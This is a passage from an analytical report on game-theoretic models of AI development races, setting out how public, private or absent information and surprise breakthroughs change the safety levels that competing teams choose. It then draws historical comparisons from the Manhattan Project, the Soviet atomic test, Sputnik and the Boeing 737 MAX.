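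The no-information case sounds artificial because a team normally knows something about itself. Armstrong and colleagues defended it in 2013 by arguing that AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. This defence is weaker now that companies release models every few months and compare them on the same benchmarks. The choice today is mostly between private and public information.

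### What a surprise would do in this model

Armstrong and colleagues did not study surprise. In their public-information case, everyone knows the true gap from the start. But their formula suggests what effect unexpected news would have if it arrived while the teams could still change their safety levels, though the following is an inference from the model, not one of its results.

Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader believes it is ahead by 0.6. It chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If everyone then learns that a breakthrough has brought the rival to within 0.2, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the risk doubles to 80%. If they learn instead that the leader is ahead by 0.9, the risk falls to 10%.

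So the effect of a breakthrough on risk depends on the gap it leaves. If a rival starts 0.6 behind and gains 0.7, it ends up 0.1 ahead and the risk is 90%. If it gains 1.5, it ends up 0.9 ahead and the risk is 10%. In this model, a modest breakthrough that brings two competitors almost level is more dangerous than a large one that puts one of them far ahead.

Once everyone knows about a breakthrough, it doesn't matter whether anyone saw it coming, because the same gap always leads to the same safety level. Surprise does matter while only one side knows. Suppose the rival has secretly closed the gap to 0.2, and the leader, still believing that it is 0.6 ahead, keeps its safety at 0.6. The rival can then win with a safety just below 0.4, so the risk of disaster is about 60%. The leader would want to know about the breakthrough so that it could stay in front, but it would do so by cutting its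 safety to 0.2, which would raise the risk to 80%.

Lower enmity makes such news less dangerous. At an enmity of 0.5, any lead above 0.5 is enough for complete safety, so a leader that learns its lead has shrunk from 0.9 to 0.6 does not need to change anything. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

Competitors could lower enmity by agreement. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the model a promise by all firms to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing becomes less bad because the losers also value the donations to some extent. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner gives away half its prize, and firms regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity is then 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.625, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. Bova and colleagues found that firms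 rarely want to withdraw from the promise after learning each other's capabilities. But somebody has to enforce it, and the winner might be powerful enough to refuse.

### When luck can decide the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, however small the difference. Real research is less predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the rest of the model but gave the weaker competitor a chance. Their competitors are two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, as before, and the first state wins with probability

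P = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning, whatever its performance. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues studied.

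Decisiveness matters because it determines how much a state gains by reducing safety. If two states know that they are exactly level, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4. Each state balances this gain against the added risk, as in the no-information case above, and chooses a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, both choose complete safety if m is below about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.44 if m is 5 and 0.11 if m is 20.

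The next table uses the same equations and assumes that enmity is 0.9 and both states know the gap. The last column shows the risk if the better performer always wins.

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster, m = 5 | Risk if the better performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 50% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 70% | 41% | 44% |
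| 1 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 84% | 10% | 0% |

Luck makes a close race much less dangerous, because neither side can be sure of winning by cutting corners. It also makes a lopsided race slightly more dangerous, because the follower still takes risks and now sometimes wins. By the same inference as before, news that a rival has drawn level would raise the risk by less in a race with more luck, but still from 10% to 56% if the leader had been a full point ahead.

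Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is less risky than private information except when the race is highly decisive. When information is public, a state can relax if it sees that the gap is wide, but it cuts safety if it sees that the gap is narrow. The second effect is larger in a highly decisive race. As decisiveness falls, evenly matched rivals who can see each other's positions quickly become more careful, because cutting safety gains them less. States with private information adjust more slowly, and weak states that can't tell how far behind they are keep taking risks. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information.

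In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information becomes the riskier of the two at m = 6. At that level, a competitor with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. The switching point is specific to this example. Even in this example, the disadvantage of public information disappears in the limit where the better performer always wins, where Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% for both.

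Nobody has measured m for a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low in new fields, where researchers are still looking for an idea that works, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. On this view, openness helps early in a race and secrecy is safer near the end. Their evidence comes from the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the uncertainty was small enough for the US to forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. However, confidence that a project will succeed is different from decisiveness, because two companies can both be sure that a larger AI model will work without knowing which of them will finish first.

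### Testing the assumptions

In both models, each team chooses its level of safety only once. As *Racing to Ruin* points out about Armstrong and colleagues' race, this rules out coordination over time. A company cannot slow down, watch whether its rival does the same and speed up again if the rival doesn't. Competitors can use information to decide when to reduce safety but not to keep an agreement, so the models probably make openness look worse than it is. Other models, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), let firms pause and resume as safety research catches up.

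The finding that a wide gap is safe may not hold in a longer race either. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Stafford and colleagues (2021), using a model of a race over time, found a wide gap riskier than a narrow one when enmity is high and safer when it is low. This disagreement is serious because the inference about surprise depends on the leader relaxing when it is far ahead.

The models also assume that capabilities are independent and spread evenly from 0 to μ. Competitors who hire from the same universities, read the same papers and buy the same chips are probably closer together than that. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 are never more than 0.2 apart, and every gap within that range is equally likely. The risk with public information is then 90%, because the average lead is only 0.1. With no information, the teams choose a safety of 0.2, so the risk is 80%. Having no information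 is still safer than having public information, but it no longer makes the race safe, because the teams know that a small cut in safety will probably decide who wins.

A third assumption is that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, but developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes instead that disaster threatens if activity passes an unknown threshold. In this model, all players choose the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more than others, and which levels are possible depends only on the most reckless player. If this is right, information about a rival's attitude to risk could matter more than information about its capability.

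Only the winner can cause a disaster in the basic versions of both models. That assumption suits a technology whose first use decides the outcome, but it suits AI less well if several companies run powerful systems at once. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the risk of disaster depend on the loser's safety too, the risk rose at all three levels of knowledge, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer. With no information and an enmity of 1, sharing responsibility equally between winner and loser can halve the safety each chooses.

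For surprise, the most important omission is that competitors learn nothing from a rival's success except who is ahead. In the models of uncertain patent races, a success can also convince doubters that the goal is feasible. A breakthrough can therefore draw in new competitors even if it leaves its maker comfortably ahead. A rival's experience can also make a firm more careful. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy AI that may be unsafe. It finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. A surprise release could then make a cautious competitor wait and see what goes wrong.

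### How the number of competitors changes the result

If a breakthrough attracts a third team to the race in which enmity is 1 and μ is 2, the risk under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas rises from 0% to 33% with no information, from 33% to 50% with private information and from 42% to 53% with public information. With more teams, the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best.

Under private information, adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Polborn also finds that additional players make everyone less reckless, and that the main danger comes from having at least two players.

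Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, firms divide scarce resources such as computing power between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and a catastrophe is more likely when it does.

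Polborn worked on both models, so the disagreement comes from their assumptions rather than from rival schools of thought. The newer model fits today's AI companies better in one respect, since chips and researchers are scarce and a company has to decide how to use them. But a breakthrough can also attract new investment, in which case total resources don't stay fixed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose by succeeding. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well participate". For example, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm would lose 300 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%.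 The expected value of winning is then 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. But if a rival will build AGI anyway at the same risk, the expected value of staying out is −90.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but the critical size also determines whether they make it safer or more dangerous. They can make it safer in a market with few firms, because each firm has enough to spend on both speed and safety, but they make it more dangerous in a crowded market. A breakthrough that gets more out of the same computing power might have similar effects, although the model deals with resources, not breakthroughs.

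In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the leader considers only the gap to the second team. But in a crowded market, news that a previously unknown company has become a serious contender could make every firm less careful, even if that company is nowhere near the lead. However, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too. Revealing a company's safety plans can therefore make a race safer even when revealing its capabilities would not.

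## How did governments respond to expected and unexpected advances in nuclear weapons and spaceflight?

Companies rarely publish what they expect of a rival, but intelligence agencies write dated forecasts, and archives have since released many of them. In the 1940s and 1950s, the United States faced three real or feared advances by hostile powers. It raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which never built one. The Soviet Union then built an atomic bomb years before American analysts thought likely. It later launched a satellite roughly when analysts had said it could, but the launch still shocked the American public.

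### The German bomb that never came

The Allies had good reasons to expect a German atomic bomb, but they could not predict when it would be ready. HistoryNet notes that German physicists had a head start in the basic science and that the Allies knew they had begun uranium research two years before the Americans. When Allied commandos and bombers damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material used in one kind of nuclear reactor, the Germans quickly rebuilt it. The Allies' other evidence was fragmentary. Preston (2017) argues that this uncertainty and fear of the worst case drove the Allies to try to build a bomb first.

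The worst-case assumption about Germany was wrong. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into an industrial programme. So for most of its life the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, was racing against an opponent that had dropped out. In the patent race with single and double steps, a leader slows down once it sees that its rival has quit, but the Americans couldn't see that Germany had. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, writes that much of the project's own secrecy was meant to hide it from the Germans, though the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb when their papers on fission stopped appearing.

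This was an attempt to preempt a breakthrough that had been forecast but did not exist. It shows that an anticipated advance can intensify a race as much as a real one, at least during a world war.

The best-known test of whether hurry made the project reckless is the worry that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Edward Teller reportedly calculated that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the air, in which nuclei join and release heat that makes more nuclei join. Robert Oppenheimer, who was to lead the bomb's design, took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* repeats the reply usually attributed to Compton: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than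 to risk ending humanity. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, Compton's enmity was below 1 even towards Nazi Germany, because he thought a German victory would be better than a disaster that killed everyone.

Hans Bethe, the project's head of theory, never thought the danger was serious. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, and he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. Teller then rechecked the physics with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. They compared the energy that nitrogen nuclei in very hot air would release by fusing with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. Wherever the physics was uncertain, they chose the assumption that made the danger look greater. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, so the reaction would die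 out.

Their written report is dated 1946, a year after the first explosions, and remained classified until 1973. It ended by calling further work highly desirable because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. At the first test in July 1945, the project administrator James Conant was stunned by the length of the flash and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited.

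The project checked for the one accident that could have killed everyone. The check occupied a few theorists and took no uranium or factory space from the bomb, so nobody had to choose between safety and speed. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what the project's leaders would have done if the check had required a year of experiments.

By November 1944, the fear of a German atomic bomb had lost most of its basis. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had sent the Alsos Mission to follow the Allied armies and look for German nuclear research. The team found a large collection of papers in newly captured Strasbourg. According to the Nuclear Museum, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that the Germans had no atomic bomb and were unlikely to build one soon. The Manhattan Project continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped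 atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, nine months after Goudsmit's finding.

Doubt about the German threat partly explains why the project continued. Goudsmit was judging from captured papers while much of Germany was still out of reach, and Preston dates the Allies' knowledge that there was no threat to shortly before the surrender. Doubt can't explain the last three months, when the project went on without the fear of Germany that had started it. By then the target was Japan, which was still fighting, and the factories that made the bomb's material were already running. It is harder to say how much each of these factors mattered.

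### The Soviet test of August 1949

American analysts did put dates on the Soviet bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traced their forecasts through three years:

| Date of forecast | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | Not given separately | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | No date given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
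| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts. The test came about ten months before the earliest date in that forecast and almost four years before the most probable one. Steury notes that the forecasts had become more precise but less accurate with more analysis.

The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee in October, "I don't think we were taken by surprise," and spoke of an error of a few months. The error was that small only if measured from the earliest date in the estimate. The memo he had sent President Truman in 1948, reproduced as the Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, described that date as only "remotely possible". A test in 1949 must have seemed even less likely, so by any measure based on probability it was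 a very large surprise. The committee's chairman read out the mid-1953 date, and one senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

The analysts set aside a good clue. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviets had too little ore for such a programme, and they had no direct evidence of the deposits that the Soviets were already mining in the Urals.

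They also based their forecasts on how long the American project had taken, which ignored everything the Soviets didn't have to discover for themselves. Steury says the Soviets had help from published information, espionage and German scientists, plus the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that a bomb would work. (Steury also describes the German physicist Werner Heisenberg as on the verge of building a bomb when captured, but Goudsmit's findings contradict this.) Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. A follower that knows a technology works and has some of the leader's designs will finish earlier than a forecast based on the leader's own speed would suggest.

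Some people in Washington had prepared for the forecast to be wrong. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of nuclear weapons, wanted a way to detect foreign tests to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". By the spring of 1949 the Air Force was routinely flying filters through the air over the North Pacific. On 3 September a plane brought back radioactive debris, which triggered the system's 112th alert. Natural events had caused the previous 111. On 20 September, CIA analysts issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

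Stalin was probably surprised too. Burr writes that the Soviet leaders didn't know about the detection system and had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Americans did speed up. On 31 January 1950, four months after the announcement, Truman publicly committed the country to work on the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which uses a fission explosion to set off a far more powerful fusion reaction. A memo to Truman from the previous autumn, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs, Foreign Economic Policy*, describes the pressure for an early decision. Members of a congressional subcommittee had returned from the nuclear laboratories wanting an immediate programme at the highest priority. Several scientists had become "missionaries" for the weapon, while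 others just as distinguished opposed it.

*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes the arguments for and against developing the weapon. Opponents argued that the United States could not persuade other countries to forgo it unless it did so first. Supporters replied that the Soviets would eventually build one, and that by forgoing it the United States would be choosing to become a second-class power.

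The supporters' main argument for the hydrogen bomb didn't depend on surprise. If the Soviet test had come in mid-1953, as forecast, it would still have ended the American monopoly, and they could have made the same argument. The idea of a hydrogen bomb also predated the test. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

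Surprise probably did affect the timing. If the government had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949, it could have debated the Super in 1947 or 1948, with no deadline. Instead it held the debate in a few months, under pressure from Congress. The failed forecast also made it hard to trust any reassuring estimate of what the Soviets would do next, because analysts who had been wrong by almost four years about the first bomb could be just as wrong about a thermonuclear one. On the day he announced the decision to pursue the Super, Truman ordered a review of American strategy that was to consider the Soviets' "possible thermonuclear bomb capability", according to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*.

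The review led to NSC 68, which in April 1950 called for a huge increase in military spending. Burr describes the Soviet test as one of several stimuli for it. Spending rose sharply only after North Korea invaded the South that June, so the test doesn't fully explain the increase either. The two causes are connected, because Stalin seems to have approved the invasion partly because the bomb made him more confident.

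Truman's order was less cautious than it appeared, because it largely prejudged the decision to build a hydrogen bomb. The United States didn't yet know how to make one, and the programme was supposed to find out whether it was feasible. The officials who recommended the review had already asked whether such a programme would prejudge the larger decision. In a later memo, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, acting defence secretary Foster recalls that Truman had also ordered work on the rest of the weapon and its means of delivery to go ahead at the same time.

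The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Soviets followed in August 1953, nine months later according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Supporters of the American hydrogen bomb had been right that the Soviets could build one. The nine-month gap doesn't show whether the Soviets would have held back if the Americans had held back first.

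### Sputnik: a surprise to the public

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) shows that the CIA had expected the launch. According to a December 1955 estimate, the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. Within weeks, the agency's scientific office had moved the date up to late 1956 or early 1957, provided that the Soviets made an all-out effort. Another estimate, from March 1957, was that they could do it that year. Ryan and Keeley were writing in the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an interest in showing that it wasn't caught by surprise, but the estimates they quote were all written before the launch.

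The analysts had strategic warning, meaning they knew that a launch was likely within a certain period, but they lacked tactical warning, or knowledge of the date. In July 1957 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told the Pentagon that the evidence was too thin even to estimate a probability. An internal review the following year admitted that the agency had said only that the Soviets *could* launch a satellite in 1957, not that they *would*.

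The Soviets had been fairly open about their plans. That summer, one of their scientists told the press to expect a launch within months. Days before the launch, another told a conference in Washington that the world was "on the eve" of the first satellite.

President Eisenhower also knew that the first country to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige. The National Security Council, his main forum for defence and foreign policy, had noted this in May 1955. His administration still chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which was unfinished but could carry better instruments, over an Army proposal that might have been ready a year earlier. Eisenhower wanted a scientific project that would not delay military missiles or expose their technology. The United States came second to the Soviet Union partly because its leaders had decided that being first was not very important.

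The White House did not foresee how the public would react to Sputnik. A *Newsweek* correspondent in Boston reported "massive indifference" on the day after the launch, but within a week there was an uproar. People reasoned that if the Soviets could put up a satellite, they could drop a nuclear warhead on America. Eisenhower said that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but few believed him. He was calm because of intelligence that included photographs from U-2 spy planes, but it was secret, so he couldn't use it to reassure anyone. By the definition used here, Sputnik was an anticipated breakthrough for the White House but a surprise for voters, whose reaction drove what came next.

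### How the response to Sputnik changed

The government first brought the Army back into the satellite program. The Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun had designed a satellite launcher in 1955, but the design lost to Vanguard. The team continued its work by testing missile nose cones on a very similar rocket, the Jupiter C. In 1957 its commander, General John Medaris, set aside the remaining rockets in the hope of launching a satellite, which the Defense Department had twice refused to permit. On the night of Sputnik's launch, von Braun promised the incoming defense secretary a satellite in 60 days, and Medaris corrected this to 90.

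The Army received formal permission to launch a satellite on 8 November 1957, five days after the Soviets orbited a second satellite, with a dog on board. It launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, 84 days later and 119 days after Sputnik 1. The Army could respond quickly because its team had anticipated the breakthrough and prepared for it in spite of the government, so the rocket already existed. American technology was less far behind than the 119-day gap suggests. Eisenhower acknowledged on 9 October that the United States could already have produced a satellite if it had merged the satellite programme with the military ones.

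The larger changes took a year. *Success-and After*, part of the official Vanguard history published by the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), describes how Eisenhower responded to the public's reaction by appointing the university president James Killian as a full-time science adviser. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funded and supervised the country's space projects for some months. NASA, a civilian agency, opened on 1 October 1958. Congress also voted federal money for science education. Eisenhower saw no military emergency, but he made these expensive, lasting commitments largely because the public saw one.

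### Was Vanguard rushed?

On 6 December 1957, with reporters from around the world watching, a Vanguard rocket called TV-3 rose about four feet, fell back and exploded. NASA writes that the United States accelerated both of its satellite programmes after Sputnik. On 9 October the White House had announced that a test vehicle carrying a small satellite would fly in December. Newspapers turned this into a promise to reach orbit, and the crew at Cape Canaveral had to treat a first test as a national event. The crew certainly felt the pressure, but that alone does not show that panic caused the failure.

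At least one shortcut followed. Engineers had found that a tungsten carbide coating made the second stage's lightweight engine chamber last longer. There was no time to fit a coated chamber to TV-3, so it flew with an uncoated one that had already been fired for 50 seconds and had to last another 150. The wind on launch day was also marginal. Fifty minutes before liftoff it was 16 miles an hour and dropping, with gusts of 22, against a limit of 17.

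But neither shortcut explains the explosion. The fault was in the first stage, a type that had flown perfectly on 23 October, and the second stage never fired. Martin, the company that built the rocket, blamed low pressure in the fuel tank. General Electric, which built the engine, blamed a loose fuel line and suspected that Martin's workers had been using the pipes as ladders. The project's technical director privately thought the cause could not be determined, but he accepted Martin's version because there was no time for a long dispute. Accepting it was arguably another shortcut, though one taken after the accident. The engineers raised the minimum tank pressure by 30%, and the engine then started without incident in 14 more flights and ground firings.

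The plan to carry a satellite predated Sputnik. The White House dated the decision to fly small satellites on test vehicles to May 1957, and in July the Navy told Martin that every vehicle from TV-3 onwards should be able to carry one. EBSCO's *United States Launches Vanguard Satellite Program* instead states that the project added the satellite in response to Sputnik. A NASA table of the flights lists reaching orbit as TV-3's primary objective, but the project's director had told Eisenhower that it would be a bonus.

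Vanguard had also been rushed before Sputnik. In the summer of 1957, the Navy let Martin ship the rocket before TV-3 to Florida incomplete because that was the only chance of keeping to the schedule, though the project's director said it went against sound principles. The rocket's engine arrived with metal chips and dirt inside. After Sputnik, managers still postponed launches. On 4 December, the field manager called off the first attempt to launch TV-3 because of a frozen valve, high winds and an exhausted crew. Medaris twice postponed Explorer 1 because strong high-altitude winds threatened to destroy it.

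Vanguard was rushed, but Sputnik was only one reason for the rush, and nobody has shown that haste caused the explosion. The day before the launch, a Martin vice-president had predicted that TV-3 would not reach orbit, since three failures in seven tries were normal for such tests. The next Vanguard, launched on 5 February, broke up in flight because of an unrelated fault in its control system, and the Army's second Explorer failed in March. Vanguard 1 reached orbit on 17 March 1958. Sputnik clearly made failure more damaging, turning an ordinary test accident into a humiliation, and trading in Martin's shares had to stop for an hour and a half.

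### Why these cases do not make a rule

In all three cases, the Americans reacted less to what their rival had done than to what it might do next. They feared a German atomic bomb, then a Soviet hydrogen bomb, then Soviet missiles that could reach American cities. Each time, people who already wanted to act could now get money or permission. Specific technical checks still took place despite the pressure. Physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and launch crews waited for the wind to drop. Arguments against building a weapon at all were much less successful. They failed to prevent the decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and the Manhattan Project continued after the German threat disappeared.

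None of these cases isolates the effect of surprise. The anticipated German bomb prompted the most intense effort of the three, but this was during a world war. The Soviet bomb was a surprise and also ended a monopoly, and either could have led the United States to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Sputnik comes closest to a fair test, since one group expected it and another did not, and the surprised group demanded a faster response. But the groups also knew different things about American missiles, so Eisenhower might have stayed just as calm without any warning of the launch.

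The three cases are also poorly suited to comparing responses to expected and unexpected advances. In all of them the United States faced enemies it thought could destroy it, so enmity was close to its maximum throughout. They are famous because the United States reacted strongly, which is the selection problem described earlier. None of them is an advance that the whole country expected, that arrived on time and that drew a mild response. Even a complete list of Soviet advances would be hard to interpret, because each American reaction depended on the ones before it. When the Soviets tested their thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, the United States already had a hydrogen bomb programme under way, so a weak reaction might have meant only that there was little left to speed up.

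## How did rivals respond to expected and unexpected moves in aviation, phones and genome sequencing?

The governments in the nuclear and space races feared for their countries' survival. A company that falls behind a commercial rival usually loses only money, so the effects of surprise are easier to separate from those of fearing war. Boeing expected a rival's new plane but not its sales, Samsung knew roughly when Apple's next phone would arrive, and the publicly funded Human Genome Project had almost no warning of a private competitor.

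### Boeing and the Airbus A320neo

Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines intended to burn up to 15% less fuel, on 1 December 2010. The launch should not have surprised Boeing, whose 737 is the A320's main competitor. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *Boeing Leans Toward New 737, Not a Re-Engine* described Airbus's decision as expected before Airbus had made it. Many people assumed that Boeing would respond by fitting new engines to the existing 737.

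Boeing was leaning towards an all-new plane instead of a 737 with new engines. AIN's *Boeing Leaning Away from 737 Re-engining* reported in August 2010 that the chances of a re-engined 737 were shrinking. In January 2011 James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told employees it was "really hard to come up with a compelling business case" for one. In February Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, said he preferred a new plane at the end of the decade.

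Boeing anticipated the A320neo but underestimated how many airlines would buy it. Albaugh's forecast had some basis, since he said that every customer he talked to had trouble seeing the point of a re-engined plane. But *Race that set Boeing on crash course* (Gelles, Kitroeff and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the spring of 2011 the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, called McNerney to say that he was close to ordering hundreds of jets from Airbus. The Air Current (2019) writes that Airbus had made no secret of its plans and yet "somehow managed to take Boeing by surprise".

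Boeing then changed its plans within months. On 20 July 2011 American ordered 460 jets for $38 billion (Dunlop, 2011, *American orders 460 jets, including re-engined Boeing 737*). Airbus got 260 of the orders and Boeing 200, including 100 for 737s with new engines. Boeing (2011) acknowledged that this plane didn't yet have a final design or approval from its board. Boeing formally launched the 737 MAX on 30 August, about seven months after Albaugh had told employees that the company probably wouldn't build such a plane.

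### How the pressure continued after 2011

The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation. The 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which can cause a stall, where the wings lose lift. Albaugh had given a similar warning about Airbus's plane in January 2011, saying that bigger engines would force changes throughout it.

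Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty reading made MCAS push a Lion Air jet's nose down more than 20 times, until the pilots lost control. In March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines jet after four activations. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

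The committee found that competition with the A320neo put the programme under "tremendous financial pressure". The table lists some of the programme's decisions.

| Date | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | Re-engine the 737 instead of designing a new plane | Keep American as a customer, save time and money |
| 2012 | Cut 2,000 work hours from repeat testing of the plane's electronics | Lower costs |
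| 2013 | Leave out synthetic airspeed, a backup estimate of the plane's speed | Cost, and the risk that pilots would need simulator training |
| June 2013 | Describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system | Avoid extra costs, certification work and training |
| March 2016 | Give MCAS more power at low speeds | Meet the certification rules on stalls |
| 2018 | Raise production from 47 planes a month to 52 | Fill a record number of orders |

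Only the first of these was a quick response to a surprise. Boeing made the others one to seven years later, when it knew what Airbus was selling. The committee describes a countdown clock that managers put in a conference room in 2012 to show the time left before milestones such as the first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called it an "excitement generator" but agreed that it also reminded staff of the schedule.

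By a rough calculation, the surprise left Boeing's engineers with about seven months less than they would have had if the company had chosen to re-engine the 737 in January 2011 and kept the same delivery dates. The programme took five and a half years from launch to certification, so the extra months would have given them roughly a tenth more time, which might have reduced the early rush. According to Gelles and colleagues, one design team sometimes produced 16 technical drawings a week, twice the normal rate, and a technician received sloppy blueprints and was told somebody would clean them up later.

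It is less clear that extra time would have fixed MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane in March 2017, more than four years after the first warning and more than a year after the second.

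Boeing was influenced more by its aim to spare pilots of older 737s any simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. This gave the company a reason to play down anything new, however much time it had. Hours after approving a more powerful version of MCAS in 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know that Boeing had changed the system. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two actions.

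Production pressure later reached the factory. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor there, warned the 737's general manager about exhausted workers and poor quality control, and wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. When they met, Pierson said that the military would stop production over such problems. By his account, the manager replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. This is strong evidence of production pressure but weaker evidence that it caused the crashes, because the MCAS fault was in the design and Lion Air's bad sensor was a refurbished part that a mechanic had fitted the day before the crash.

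### Was the 737 MAX really rushed?

Boeing told the *New York Times* that "a multiyear process could hardly be considered rushed". Thomas (2019), in *Boeing did not rush 737 MAX design*, points out that the MAX took four and a half years from launch to first flight, while Boeing designed and built the all-new 747 and its factory in just under four. The MAX then went through 2,000 hours of flight tests. Employees who described a frantic pace also said they finished the project confident that the plane was safe.

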